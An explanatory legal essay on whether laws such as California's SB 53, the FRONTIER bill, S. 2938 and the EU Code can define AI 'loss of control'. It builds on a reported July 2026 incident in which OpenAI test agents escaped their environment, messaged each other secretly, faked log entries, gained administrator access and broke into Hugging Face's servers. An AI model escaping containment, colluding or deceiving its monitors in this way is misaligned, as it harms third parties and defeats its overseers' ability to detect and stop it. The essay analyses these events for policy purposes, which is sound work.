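# Whether the law can describe an AI system as uncooperative or uncontrollable

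## The question and the legal terms it uses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps, without a human approving each one. OpenAI says that no human directed the attack and that it learned of its own part in it a week later. Lawmakers have begun to write rules for such events that refer to models evading control, deceiving their developers or subverting shutdown, but most of these rules don't define "control". The question is whether a law that calls an AI system uncooperative or uncontrollable describes anything definite, and what it would have to specify to do so.

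### The incident of July 2026

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now a public product. Both ran with fewer safeguards than the public products have. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

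*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best counts. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, produced it with Redwood Research at OpenAI's invitation. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. These numbers are estimates, because the three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and used AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading.

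Warnings had come in late May, during training, when an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. Another came on 4 July, when heavy agent traffic knocked out an internal software service. The people who led the response did not know about the message board. They repaired the service, and the tests resumed.

Hugging Face found the intruder before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that it had detected a break-in earlier that week, that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out from end to end, and that the company did not yet know which model was involved. According to the journalist Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried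 about its own data. On 19 July a security alert inside OpenAI flagged unusual activity, and staff began to stop the test runs. The next day they traced the Hugging Face break-in to their own agents. OpenAI (2026) admitted this in a public statement on 21 July and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's side.

When the attack ended is hard to say. METR found that many of the agents' runs cut off early on 12 July but could not establish why. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, with about two and a half days of activity inside its own systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. But from 13 to 19 July, agents were still moving through OpenAI's internal network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI kept running its test for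 six days after the activity at Hugging Face had subsided.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and that it has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also gives a different version of the discovery, writing that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. The two versions are closer than they seem, because Hugging Face publicly announced the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI's staff traced it to its source through the company's own alert on 19 July. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes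 After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

OpenAI and Bonta agree on most of the facts but describe them in opposite ways. OpenAI writes that agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack the foreseeable result of a company's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. It can matter a great deal whether a statute focuses on the system, as OpenAI does, or on the company, as Bonta does.

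### Two words that come apart

People discussing the incident tend to treat the agents' failure to do as they were told and the failure of anyone to stop them as one complaint. A dog that sits down on the pavement and ignores its name is uncooperative, but its owner can still control it if it is on a leash. A runaway train is uncontrollable even though it has not disobeyed any order.

A system is uncooperative if it does not follow a valid instruction that it received and was able to follow. Applying the word therefore requires knowing the instruction, and in the Hugging Face case the public does not know it. Forlini points out that OpenAI's technical report omits the specific prompt that its researchers gave the agents. OpenAI certainly intended the agents to stay isolated, but building that intention into their environment is not the same as instructing them to stay isolated. Some of the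 agents' recorded reasoning suggests that they classed the attack as outside their task. This is some evidence of what they were told, but it cannot replace the missing prompt.

A system is uncontrollable if the people responsible for it cannot direct, correct or stop its behaviour when they need to. In the July incident, OpenAI seems to have had the means to end the test runs all along. It began to use them on 19 July, within a day of the alert; until then it had not known that it needed to. California alleges that on 20 September another OpenAI agent got out of its test environment during a training run; OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. If a legal definition of control required only a working off switch, OpenAI would have been in control on both occasions, and few people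 would want the word to cover that. If the definition also required someone to notice and act in time, the drafters would have to specify how much time.

### An event, a property or a status

"Uncontrollable" can also enter a statute as three different sorts of claim, and each needs its own proof.

A law may describe loss of control in the strict sense, a past event in which people who could direct, correct or stop a system became unable to do so. Logs and witnesses can establish such an event, but somebody has to decide when it began. OpenAI's timeline for the Hugging Face case includes several possible starting points: 12 May, when an agent left the first note for others; 26 May, when one first reached the internet without permission; 8 July, when agents rebuilt the message board; and 11 July, when the attack itself began. It is also hard to decide how many incidents occurred. According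 to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time of the lawsuit but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. Bonta attributes the gap to a lack of candour, and he may be right. But he uses "loss of control" repeatedly in his opening paragraphs without defining it, and two honest people could count the same logs and get different totals. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the 80 are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

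A law may instead describe a property of a system, such as that it cannot be controlled. That is a claim about what would happen if people tried to control it, and it goes beyond any one event. A driver who skids on ice has lost control of a controllable car. A clean record doesn't prove much either, since a car with no brakes may sit in a garage for years without hurting anyone. The property also depends on the system's surroundings. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model that drove the attack, encrypted it and restricted access to it, and in that state the model can do nothing. A statement that a model is or is not controllable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the operating conditions, meaning the stated circumstances in which the claim is supposed to hold: the safeguards, the tools, the network and who is watching.

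A law may instead confer a status by treating a whole class of systems as beyond control, regardless of how any individual system would behave. Drink-driving rules work this way in many countries. A driver over the legal alcohol limit commits an offence even if he drove well, because the legislature has set the limit and the prosecution only has to prove his alcohol level. For AI systems, the status might depend on the computing power used in training or on a score on a test of hacking skill. Such a rule is easy to apply but will be wrong about some systems, and legislators who choose it accept those errors.

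### Four ideas the law already has

The law already has terms for things that act, obey or get out of control. Four older legal ideas recur in nearly every argument about AI systems, and people use all four loosely in ordinary speech.

In law, agency is a relationship in which one party acts for another and under the other's direction. If a firm sends its office assistant to buy a printer on the firm's account, the assistant is the agent and the firm is the principal. Engineers use "agent" for any software that takes actions towards a goal, so calling a program an AI agent does not make it an agent in the legal sense. An assistant who spends three times the agreed sum has breached a duty to the firm, and the firm can hold the assistant responsible. It is much less clear what the equivalent would be when the buyer is a program.

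The mental element, which criminal lawyers call *mens rea*, is the state of mind that a legal rule requires, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Someone who takes a stranger's umbrella from a restaurant, honestly believing it is her own, is not a thief, but she may well be one if she knows it belongs to someone else. Words such as "deceive" and "evade" seem to imply a mental element, so a drafter who uses them in an AI statute has to decide whether to require proof of that element, presume it, or define the words so that they don't require it.

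In most legal settings, control is a power that a particular person has over a particular thing. A shopkeeper is responsible for a puddle on her shop floor because she can mop it up or close the aisle, while a customer who walks past it usually is not. She has control even if she does neither. Calling something "uncontrollable" leaves out who is unable to control it. In the first days of the July attack, Hugging Face could not stop the agents at the source, but OpenAI could have ended their runs.

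Compliance in the thin sense is conduct that matches a rule or an order. In the thick sense, the conduct must also happen because of the rule or order. Suppose two cars are stopped at a red light, one because its driver saw the signal and braked, the other because its engine died. Both drivers have complied in the thin sense, but only the one who braked has complied in the thick sense. A law that requires a model to "comply with shutdown commands" could mean either. Thin compliance can be checked by sending the command and watching what happens, while thick compliance also requires some account of why the model stopped.

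### What a legal description is for

A description in a statute has legal consequences when it applies. It may be a legal trigger, a fact that sets off a consequence such as a duty to report. (Whether any law obliged OpenAI to report the July incident depends on the particular statutes.) It may help allocate liability by settling who pays for the harm and whether the victim must prove fault or can rely on strict liability, which requires no such proof. It may justify an order to stop. Or it may assign a status, which attaches ongoing duties to everything in the class.

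These jobs suit different kinds of claim. A duty to report suits a claim that an event has happened. An order to stop governs future conduct, so a judge will look for a continuing danger, and a single past accident may not be enough. The California lawsuit contains both kinds of request. Bonta seeks civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every past violation proved at trial. He also seeks an injunction and an order to end the alleged danger, which concern what OpenAI does next. Neither request depends on the phrase "loss of control". His legal claims are public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people, and unfair competition, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A court could therefore decide the case without defining what it means to lose control of an AI system.

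That suggests a modest test of whether a description is meaningful in law. Inspectors, regulators and judges must be able to apply it to actual cases with evidence they can get. Two officials with the same facts must usually reach the same answer, and some consequence must follow. "Over the alcohol limit" passes easily. "Loss of control", without a further definition, does poorly on consistency. If a statute gave a developer 15 days to report from the date of the event, one inspector could count from 26 May and another from 11 July. Counting from 26 May, the deadline would have passed a month before the attack on Hugging Face began.

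A description can pass the test without being precise. Courts have applied "reasonable care" for generations without a formula, and they agree on most cases but disagree on borderline ones. The description also need not capture what the system is really like inside. The law treats a company as a person for many purposes, even though nobody believes a company is alive.

This test is too lenient in one respect. A legislature could declare every model trained in an odd-numbered year uncontrollable and ban it. Inspectors would seldom disagree about which models were covered, and the ban would follow, so the description would be meaningful by this test. It would also be absurd, because the year a model was trained has nothing to do with whether anyone can direct, correct or stop it. A proposed definition of control can therefore fail either because the law can't apply it or because it covers the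 wrong systems.

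## What current laws and bills say, and how they applied in 2026

Three American states have passed laws requiring AI developers to report certain dangerous events, including loss of control. California came first with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with Senate Bill 315 in 2026. The U.S. Congress has two bills on the subject but has passed neither, and the European Union has a voluntary code of practice. One of the federal bills is too broad and would count a badly formatted chatbot answer as a loss of control. The state laws are so narrow that OpenAI probably did not have to report a break-in by hundreds of agents.

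### How SB 53 uses "control"

SB 53 mentions control in two definitions. "Catastrophic risk" covers the dangers developers must plan for, and "critical safety incident" covers the events they must report.

The codified text that CounselStack publishes defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. (A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so only very large systems qualify.) The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or something like a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

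The definition therefore covers a model that evades its developer's control only if somebody could foresee a disaster on that scale. A model that copied itself to a rented server and then did nothing would not meet the definition by that act alone, even though it would have evaded control in any ordinary sense.

The word "evading" also suggests a purpose, as when a fugitive evades the police. SB 53 has no definition that would help, so a court would have to decide whether a model evades control when a software fault puts it beyond control, or only when the model's own actions are aimed at escaping control.

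Because the statute refers to control by a "developer or user", a model can evade one party's control by obeying the other. If a user asks for a nerve agent recipe and the model refuses, as its developer trained it to, it is outside the user's control. If the user then tricks it into answering, it has evaded the developer's control instead. The threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion keeps nearly all such cases out of the statute. Without it, almost any conflict between a developer's rules and a user's wishes would count as evading somebody's control.

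The list of critical safety incidents has four entries. They are:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), or theft or alteration of them, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- certain kinds of deception by the model against its developer.

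According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Counting from discovery avoids disputes about when the incident began, but a developer that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents.

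The loss-of-control entry does not specify who has to lose control. If thieves copy a model and use it to kill someone, the developer has lost control of that copy to the thieves. The separate entry for weights suggests that the legislature meant something else by loss of control, but the text does not exclude this case.

California courts often look at committee reports when the words of a statute are unclear, and this one would point them towards a very broad meaning. The committee describes loss of control as models operating in harmful ways "without the direct control of a human overseer". Its first example is a program that learned to play a boat-racing video game. The program drove in circles around a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than winning the race. The programmers didn't want this result, but nothing in the example suggests that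 they couldn't switch the program off. AI agents also normally work without direct human control, because they are meant to act on their own.

California has not had to decide what "loss of control" means in its incident list, because the question arises only once someone has been injured. The injury requirement may have been added late. The committee records that amendments in September 2025, made to address opponents' concerns, narrowed "certain categories" of incident to those that actually result in harm.

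### The deception clause

Deception is the only entry on the list that requires no actual harm. It applies when a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring". The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The plural "controls" is an improvement because it refers to specific measures, such as a network filter, an activity log or an approval step, while "control" refers to a power that a developer's claim to have is easy to dispute. An engineer can list the controls and check which ones failed.

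"Deceptive" is harder to apply because it may require an intention to mislead. A fuel gauge that sticks at half full will mislead the driver, but nobody would call it deceptive. If the word does require intention, someone has to prove it, and SB 53 contains no guidance on what would count as intention in a model. California's legislature could have avoided this problem by covering any false record that a model creates about its own activity, whatever the cause, but it did not.

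The exception for evaluations has a sensible purpose, because a duty to report every lie would discourage developers from testing whether a model will lie to its overseers. But under the exception, whether a lie must be reported depends on what the test was designed to elicit, and the developer writes the design documents. A company that described all its tests as broad searches for undesirable behaviour would have a ready excuse for reporting little.

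### Asking whether a human would have committed a crime

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes conduct by an AI system "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. This wording covers the conduct without declaring that software can commit a crime. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, a 2026 commentary in the Los Angeles Times, similarly describes OpenAI's system as having committed what might be "a string of white-collar felonies if it were human".

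To apply the test, an official describes what the system did, imagines a person doing the same thing, and checks whether that person would be guilty. This avoids any debate about whether a machine can be guilty. The system faces no charge, and the result only helps determine what the developer must plan for and report.

SB 53 involves imagining a human doing what the AI did, but it doesn't specify that human's state of mind, and the listed crimes require a mental element as well as a physical one. Suppose an AI agent that runs a hospital's drug pumps raises a patient's dose and the patient dies. A nurse who did that in order to kill the patient would be guilty of murder, while a nurse who did it after misreading the chart might be guilty of a lesser offence or of nothing.

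It seems better for an official to infer an AI system's state of mind from its behaviour, as juries do with human defendants. Assuming the most innocent state of mind available would mean that hardly anything the system did was murder, while leaving out the mental element would make every fatal mistake qualify. If the agent looked up the lethal dose, set the pump to exactly that and turned off the alarm, it would be reasonable to treat its conduct as the equivalent of murder. SB 53 permits that reading but doesn't require it.

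This problem doesn't arise for cyberattacks, because SB 53 lists them separately and doesn't require anyone to imagine that a human carried them out. The law doesn't define "cyberattack" either, but the central case is presumably an unauthorised intrusion into another company's servers, and server logs are good evidence of an intrusion.

### The FRONTIER bill takes away the harm requirement

In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill now before Congress. It borrows most of California's wording, including the human-equivalent crime test (with "an individual" in place of "a human"). It lists the same four types of critical safety incident, but unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. The full loss-of-control clause is "loss of control of such model".

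This fixes the most obvious gap in SB 53, but it relies much more on an undefined word. Most people would call the July incident a loss of control. But OpenAI could apparently have ended the test runs at any time. Its lawyers could argue that a company has not lost control of something it can switch off, and the bill contains no definition that rules out this argument.

The number of reports would be just as uncertain. Depending on how OpenAI interpreted the bill's phrase, it could have owed the government 27 reports or more than 80, the two totals in California's lawsuit.

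The bill leaves some definitions to regulators. For example, its rulemaking section directs a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write criteria for when a change to a model is a "substantial modification", but it includes no such instruction for loss of control. Both this bill and SB 53 also use "control" in its business sense, to identify companies that belong to the same group. Company lawyers know that meaning well, but it doesn't help decide whether anyone controls a model.

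### S. 2938 covers almost everything

The other federal bill does have a definition, and a long one. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in the U.S. Congress on 29 September 2025. Its "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
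- deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set;
- changes operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals other than the intended ones;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity.

Only the last of these requires harm. Suppose a shop instructs its chatbot to answer in plain text, and the chatbot uses bullet points. It has behaved "contrary to its instruction", so this is a loss-of-control scenario, in the same category as a system disabling its own off switch.

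Some systems would meet the definition whatever they did, because the bill sets no order of priority between designers and operators. If the shop tells the chatbot to read out a customer's password and the chatbot's developer has trained it never to do so, the chatbot must either behave contrary to its operator's instruction by refusing or deviate from its designer's rules by complying.

S. 2938 problematically puts uncooperative and uncontrollable systems in the same category. A chatbot that doesn't follow a shop's formatting instructions is a nuisance, but the shop hasn't lost control, because it can rewrite the instructions, buy a different chatbot or turn this one off. Of the bill's seven descriptions, only the one about subverting oversight or shutdown clearly concerns people's ability to stop or correct the system.

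The definition would do less damage than this suggests, because the bill attaches no penalty to a loss-of-control scenario itself. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy to collect data on how likely advanced AI systems are to cause "adverse AI incidents", which include loss-of-control scenarios. Developers would face fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part, but not for a bad result. Even so, with a definition this broad, the data would not show Congress which models to worry about, because nearly every model ignores an instruction now and then and so would be almost certain to produce a loss-of-control scenario.

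S. 2938 also covers "scheming behavior", meaning behaviour "to deceive human designers or operators", such as hiding "true capabilities and objectives" or attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. This definition depends on a mental element more heavily than anything in SB 53. Someone would have to establish what the system's true objectives were and that it was hiding them rather than just failing to mention them. The bill also counts an attempt at any of these incidents as an incident. In criminal law an attempt normally requires intent, so an official would have to find that the system intended to scheme.

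### The European definition

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can follow to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It describes loss of control as a risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception and resistance to modification as possible causes of that loss, not as part of its definition.

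That definition gives much better answers in the easy cases. The chatbot with its bullet points falls outside the definition because the shop can still direct it, change it and shut it down. A model that nobody can shut down meets the definition, even if the model has no objectives and the cause is a software fault.

But the Code does not specify which humans must have the ability, or how often their attempts must succeed for it to count as reliable. It also defines a risk for developers to assess, so an inspector would have to adapt the definition to determine whether a loss of control had already happened.

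The table's entries for SB 53's loss-of-control and deception clauses also apply to New York and Illinois, which use the same definition of a critical safety incident.

| Clause | Mental state | Conduct of the system | Relation to a controller | Harm | Is "control" defined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, evading control | Perhaps ("evading") | Yes | Yes, developer or user | Risk of mass harm | No |
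| SB 53, human-equivalent crime | Yes, through the crime | Yes | Yes, no meaningful oversight | Risk of mass harm | Word not used |
| SB 53, loss of control | No | No | Yes, but controller not named | Death or bodily injury | No |
| SB 53, deceptive techniques | Probably | Yes | Yes, developer | Increased catastrophic risk | No, but it refers to "controls or monitoring" |
| FRONTIER bill, loss of control | No | No | Yes, but controller not named | None | No |
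| S. 2938, loss-of-control scenario | In part (goals) | Yes | Yes, designers or operators | In one of seven descriptions | Only by a list of behaviours |
| S. 2938, scheming behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes, designers or operators | None | Word not used |
| EU Code, loss of control | No | No | Yes, "humans" | None | Yes, as three abilities |

### Why the July break-in was not reportable

California officials had an early chance to apply SB 53 in the summer of 2026. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that legislators held a hearing on 10 August about the OpenAI attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told them that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His statement was not a formal ruling.

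Two lawyers had already explained how that could be. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, went through the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of the four entries require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to the deaths of more than 50 people. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so those three drop out. (New York's law could not have required a report in any case, because it takes effect only on 1 January 2027.)

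The remaining question is deception, and Arnold and Llerena had doubts about each step of the analysis. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which could count as deceptive. But they might only have been using every available means to solve the task, and in July there was no public information on whether they had tried to hide their actions. The exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking skill in a closed environment and, as far as the lawyers knew, not to produce an attack on a real company.

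They thought the requirement of a materially increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet. Most improvements in AI capability increase the damage an agent could do, so such an increase can't be enough to meet the requirement. And an intrusion that injured nobody and cost relatively little falls far short of mass casualties.

METR published its investigation in late August, after both the legal analysis and Snow's statement. Mission Local reports that METR found agents leaving each other secret messages and faking parts of their own activity logs. This is substantial new evidence of deceptive techniques, although someone would still have to show that the false entries served to defeat OpenAI's monitoring.

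Snow's conclusion about catastrophic risk is also open to dispute, though it is probably the better reading of SB 53. Under SB 53, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one route to catastrophe, and the July attack was such an attack on a much smaller scale. A determined regulator could have argued that a successful small attack shows an increased risk of a large one.

The loss-of-control entry would not have applied even with a clear definition of control, because it requires death or injury and nobody died or was injured. California's most urgent problem in July was therefore the harm requirement. The lack of a definition would become urgent if a legislature removed that requirement, as the FRONTIER bill would.

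Arnold and Llerena object more generally that the law makes reporting depend on facts that an investigation would often need to establish. A developer must report only if the model deceived it and the deception shows an increased risk to the public, so reports may come too late to help prevent harm.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the outcome, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable as a general principle, since companies might otherwise have to report even a stolen laptop. It is less persuasive when AI agents attack another company by themselves, which is close to the law's main concern.

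Besides its incident list, SB 53 has planning and reporting requirements that bear on such events. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models that get round oversight mechanisms while the developer is using them internally. They must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of these internal risks, by default every three months. These requirements mean OpenAI must consider such behaviour in advance, but they didn't oblige it to tell California when the behaviour occurred. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

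Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Wiener may be right, since the bill was much broader than SB 53. But the shutdown requirement alone would probably not have helped, because for most of July OpenAI didn't know there was anything to shut down.

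### OpenAI's proposal to name the conduct

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company described these incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections to stop models from getting around a developer's own security.

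The wording about third parties requires neither a theory of control nor a mental element. Security staff routinely determine whether something got past a company's security and reached its confidential files. Hugging Face could have determined this on the day it found the intruder, before it knew whose model was responsible or whether anyone still controlled it.

However, the phrase is both too broad and too narrow to replace "loss of control". It would cover an AI agent that a company hired to break into its systems and find weak points, because the agent would still be bypassing a third party's security controls, even with permission. Adding "without authorisation" would fix that. A harder problem is that the phrase leaves out agents that harm no third party, so it would not have covered the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network in July. The stronger internal security that OpenAI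 requested might have made that activity less likely, but would not have brought it under the phrase.

The proposal as described would also impose a duty to monitor, so it would not by itself have made the July attack reportable. Legislators could easily add the same words to the list of critical safety incidents.

Some have questioned OpenAI's motives, though these don't affect whether the wording is any good. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as saying that the new duties could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford them. Kimura accepts that the protections may still be necessary. Accounts also differ on how far OpenAI has changed its mind. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, while Diario TI's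 *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* notes that its letter to Newsom that August did not name the bill.

Arnold and Llerena would go further than OpenAI. They want developers to report loss of control or deception even if there is no harm. Neither would be necessary for a report, because developers would also report events that were unexpected, that revealed advanced capabilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that showed a safety measure failing. The July attack would qualify on each of the last two grounds, without anyone having to define control. They also suggest asking how much time and effort it took to stop the harm or regain control, which would provide at least one way to measure loss of control.

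### Where the bills stood in December 2026

California appears not to have changed SB 53's incident definitions. Its legislative session ended on 31 August, only ten days after OpenAI's post (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*). Legislators questioned AI executives and experts at another hearing in October, and some called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a multi-author Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to work on.

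The FRONTIER bill has not become law and may soon change substantially. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would require reports on more kinds of safety incident and would override only state laws that are less strict. Her office says that under the original bill, federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the federal wording would have mattered far more than California's.

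S. 2938, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced, went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law either. If Congress does not pass both federal bills before its current term ends in early January 2027, any bill left unpassed will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

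## The view that only people can comply or refuse

Legislators built SB 53, the FRONTIER bill and S. 2938 around things a model might do, such as evading control or deceiving its developer. Many lawyers think this approach is wrong because only a person or a company can comply with a rule or refuse to. On this view, calling an AI system uncooperative is a category mistake. A thermostat that leaves a room cold, for example, has not disobeyed anybody. These lawyers conclude that a statute should describe what the developers and users did.

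The view works well for deciding who pays for harm, but less well in criminal law. The main American hacking statute requires somebody to have intended the break-in, and when an AI agent breaks in unprompted, there may be nobody who intended it.

### Duties and sanctions

A legal duty works on people who can understand it and would lose something by breaking it. If a court fines a haulage firm for overloading its lorries, the firm's managers have a reason to load the next lorry properly. An AI agent has no money to lose. A court could order its deletion, but the company that owns it would bear the loss. Developers can change a model's behaviour by penalising some of its outputs in training, which looks a little like deterrence. But the developer does the training, so a judge who wanted the behaviour changed would order the developer to change it.

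Bryson, Diamantis and Grant gave a well-known version of this argument in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), an article on whether the law should recognise "synthetic persons". They accept that a legislature could make software a legal person, since companies already are, but they think it would be a bad idea. Someone harmed by the software might win in court against a defendant that had no assets and that no judge could punish, while the people who built the software and profited from it escaped liability. A firm could even set up such a legal person to take on its riskiest work.

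Some states have denied legal personhood to AI systems. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and inanimate objects, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. Ohio legislators introduced a bill in 2025 that would also declare AI systems nonsentient and make their owners and developers responsible for the harm the systems cause. These laws prevent an AI system from holding rights or duties, but a statute can still describe what the system did, just as a building code can call a staircase unsafe without making it a person.

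The argument also counts only against "uncooperative", because a system can be uncontrollable without having refused an order. Someone who agrees with Bryson and her co-authors can still want a statute about uncontrollable AI systems, provided it specifies who lacks control. Even "uncooperative" is acceptable if it means only that a system failed to follow a command, which doesn't require a mind. An office printer fails in this way when it receives a valid command and prints nothing. Calling the printer uncooperative is a mistake if it implies that the printer owed somebody obedience.

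A law cannot describe only people, even if only people can comply or refuse. A duty to report has to start from some event, and in July the event was that agents got into Hugging Face's servers. A drafter who takes this view can remove "deceive" and "evade" from the bill but still has to describe what the software did.

### "The AI did it"

Another practical worry is that a company will use any description of its system as the wrongdoer to excuse itself. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair competition laws. According to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a guide by the law firm Dickinson Wright, the nonprofit argues that OpenAI can't avoid the consequences of unsafe actions by claiming that "an AI did it".

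Agency law already makes this excuse difficult. The Restatement (Third) of Agency is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often follow it, although it doesn't bind them. As Dickinson Wright explain, it treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it and not as an agent in the legal sense. This is worse for companies than if the program were a legal agent. If a delivery driver takes the firm's van to the seaside for the day and hits a cyclist there, the firm may escape liability because the driver was on what lawyers call a frolic of his own. OpenAI could try the same argument about the trip to Hugging Face if an AI agent were a legal agent, but the argument doesn't apply to an instrument.

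In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the tribunal held the airline liable for the mistake. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

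Senator Josh Hawley has made the most prominent political case for this view. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. He objected to companies that claim their products are out of control and then avoid responsibility for the damage. He and Senator Dick Durbin had already introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would "classify AI systems as products", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), so that people could sue over a harmful AI system as they can over a defective toy car. The bill's text, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, has separate sections on the liability of developers and of deployers, who put a system to use, and a part on "unconscionable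 liability limitations". That part matters because AI companies use contracts that shift responsibility to their customers. Dickinson Wright cites one large provider whose terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

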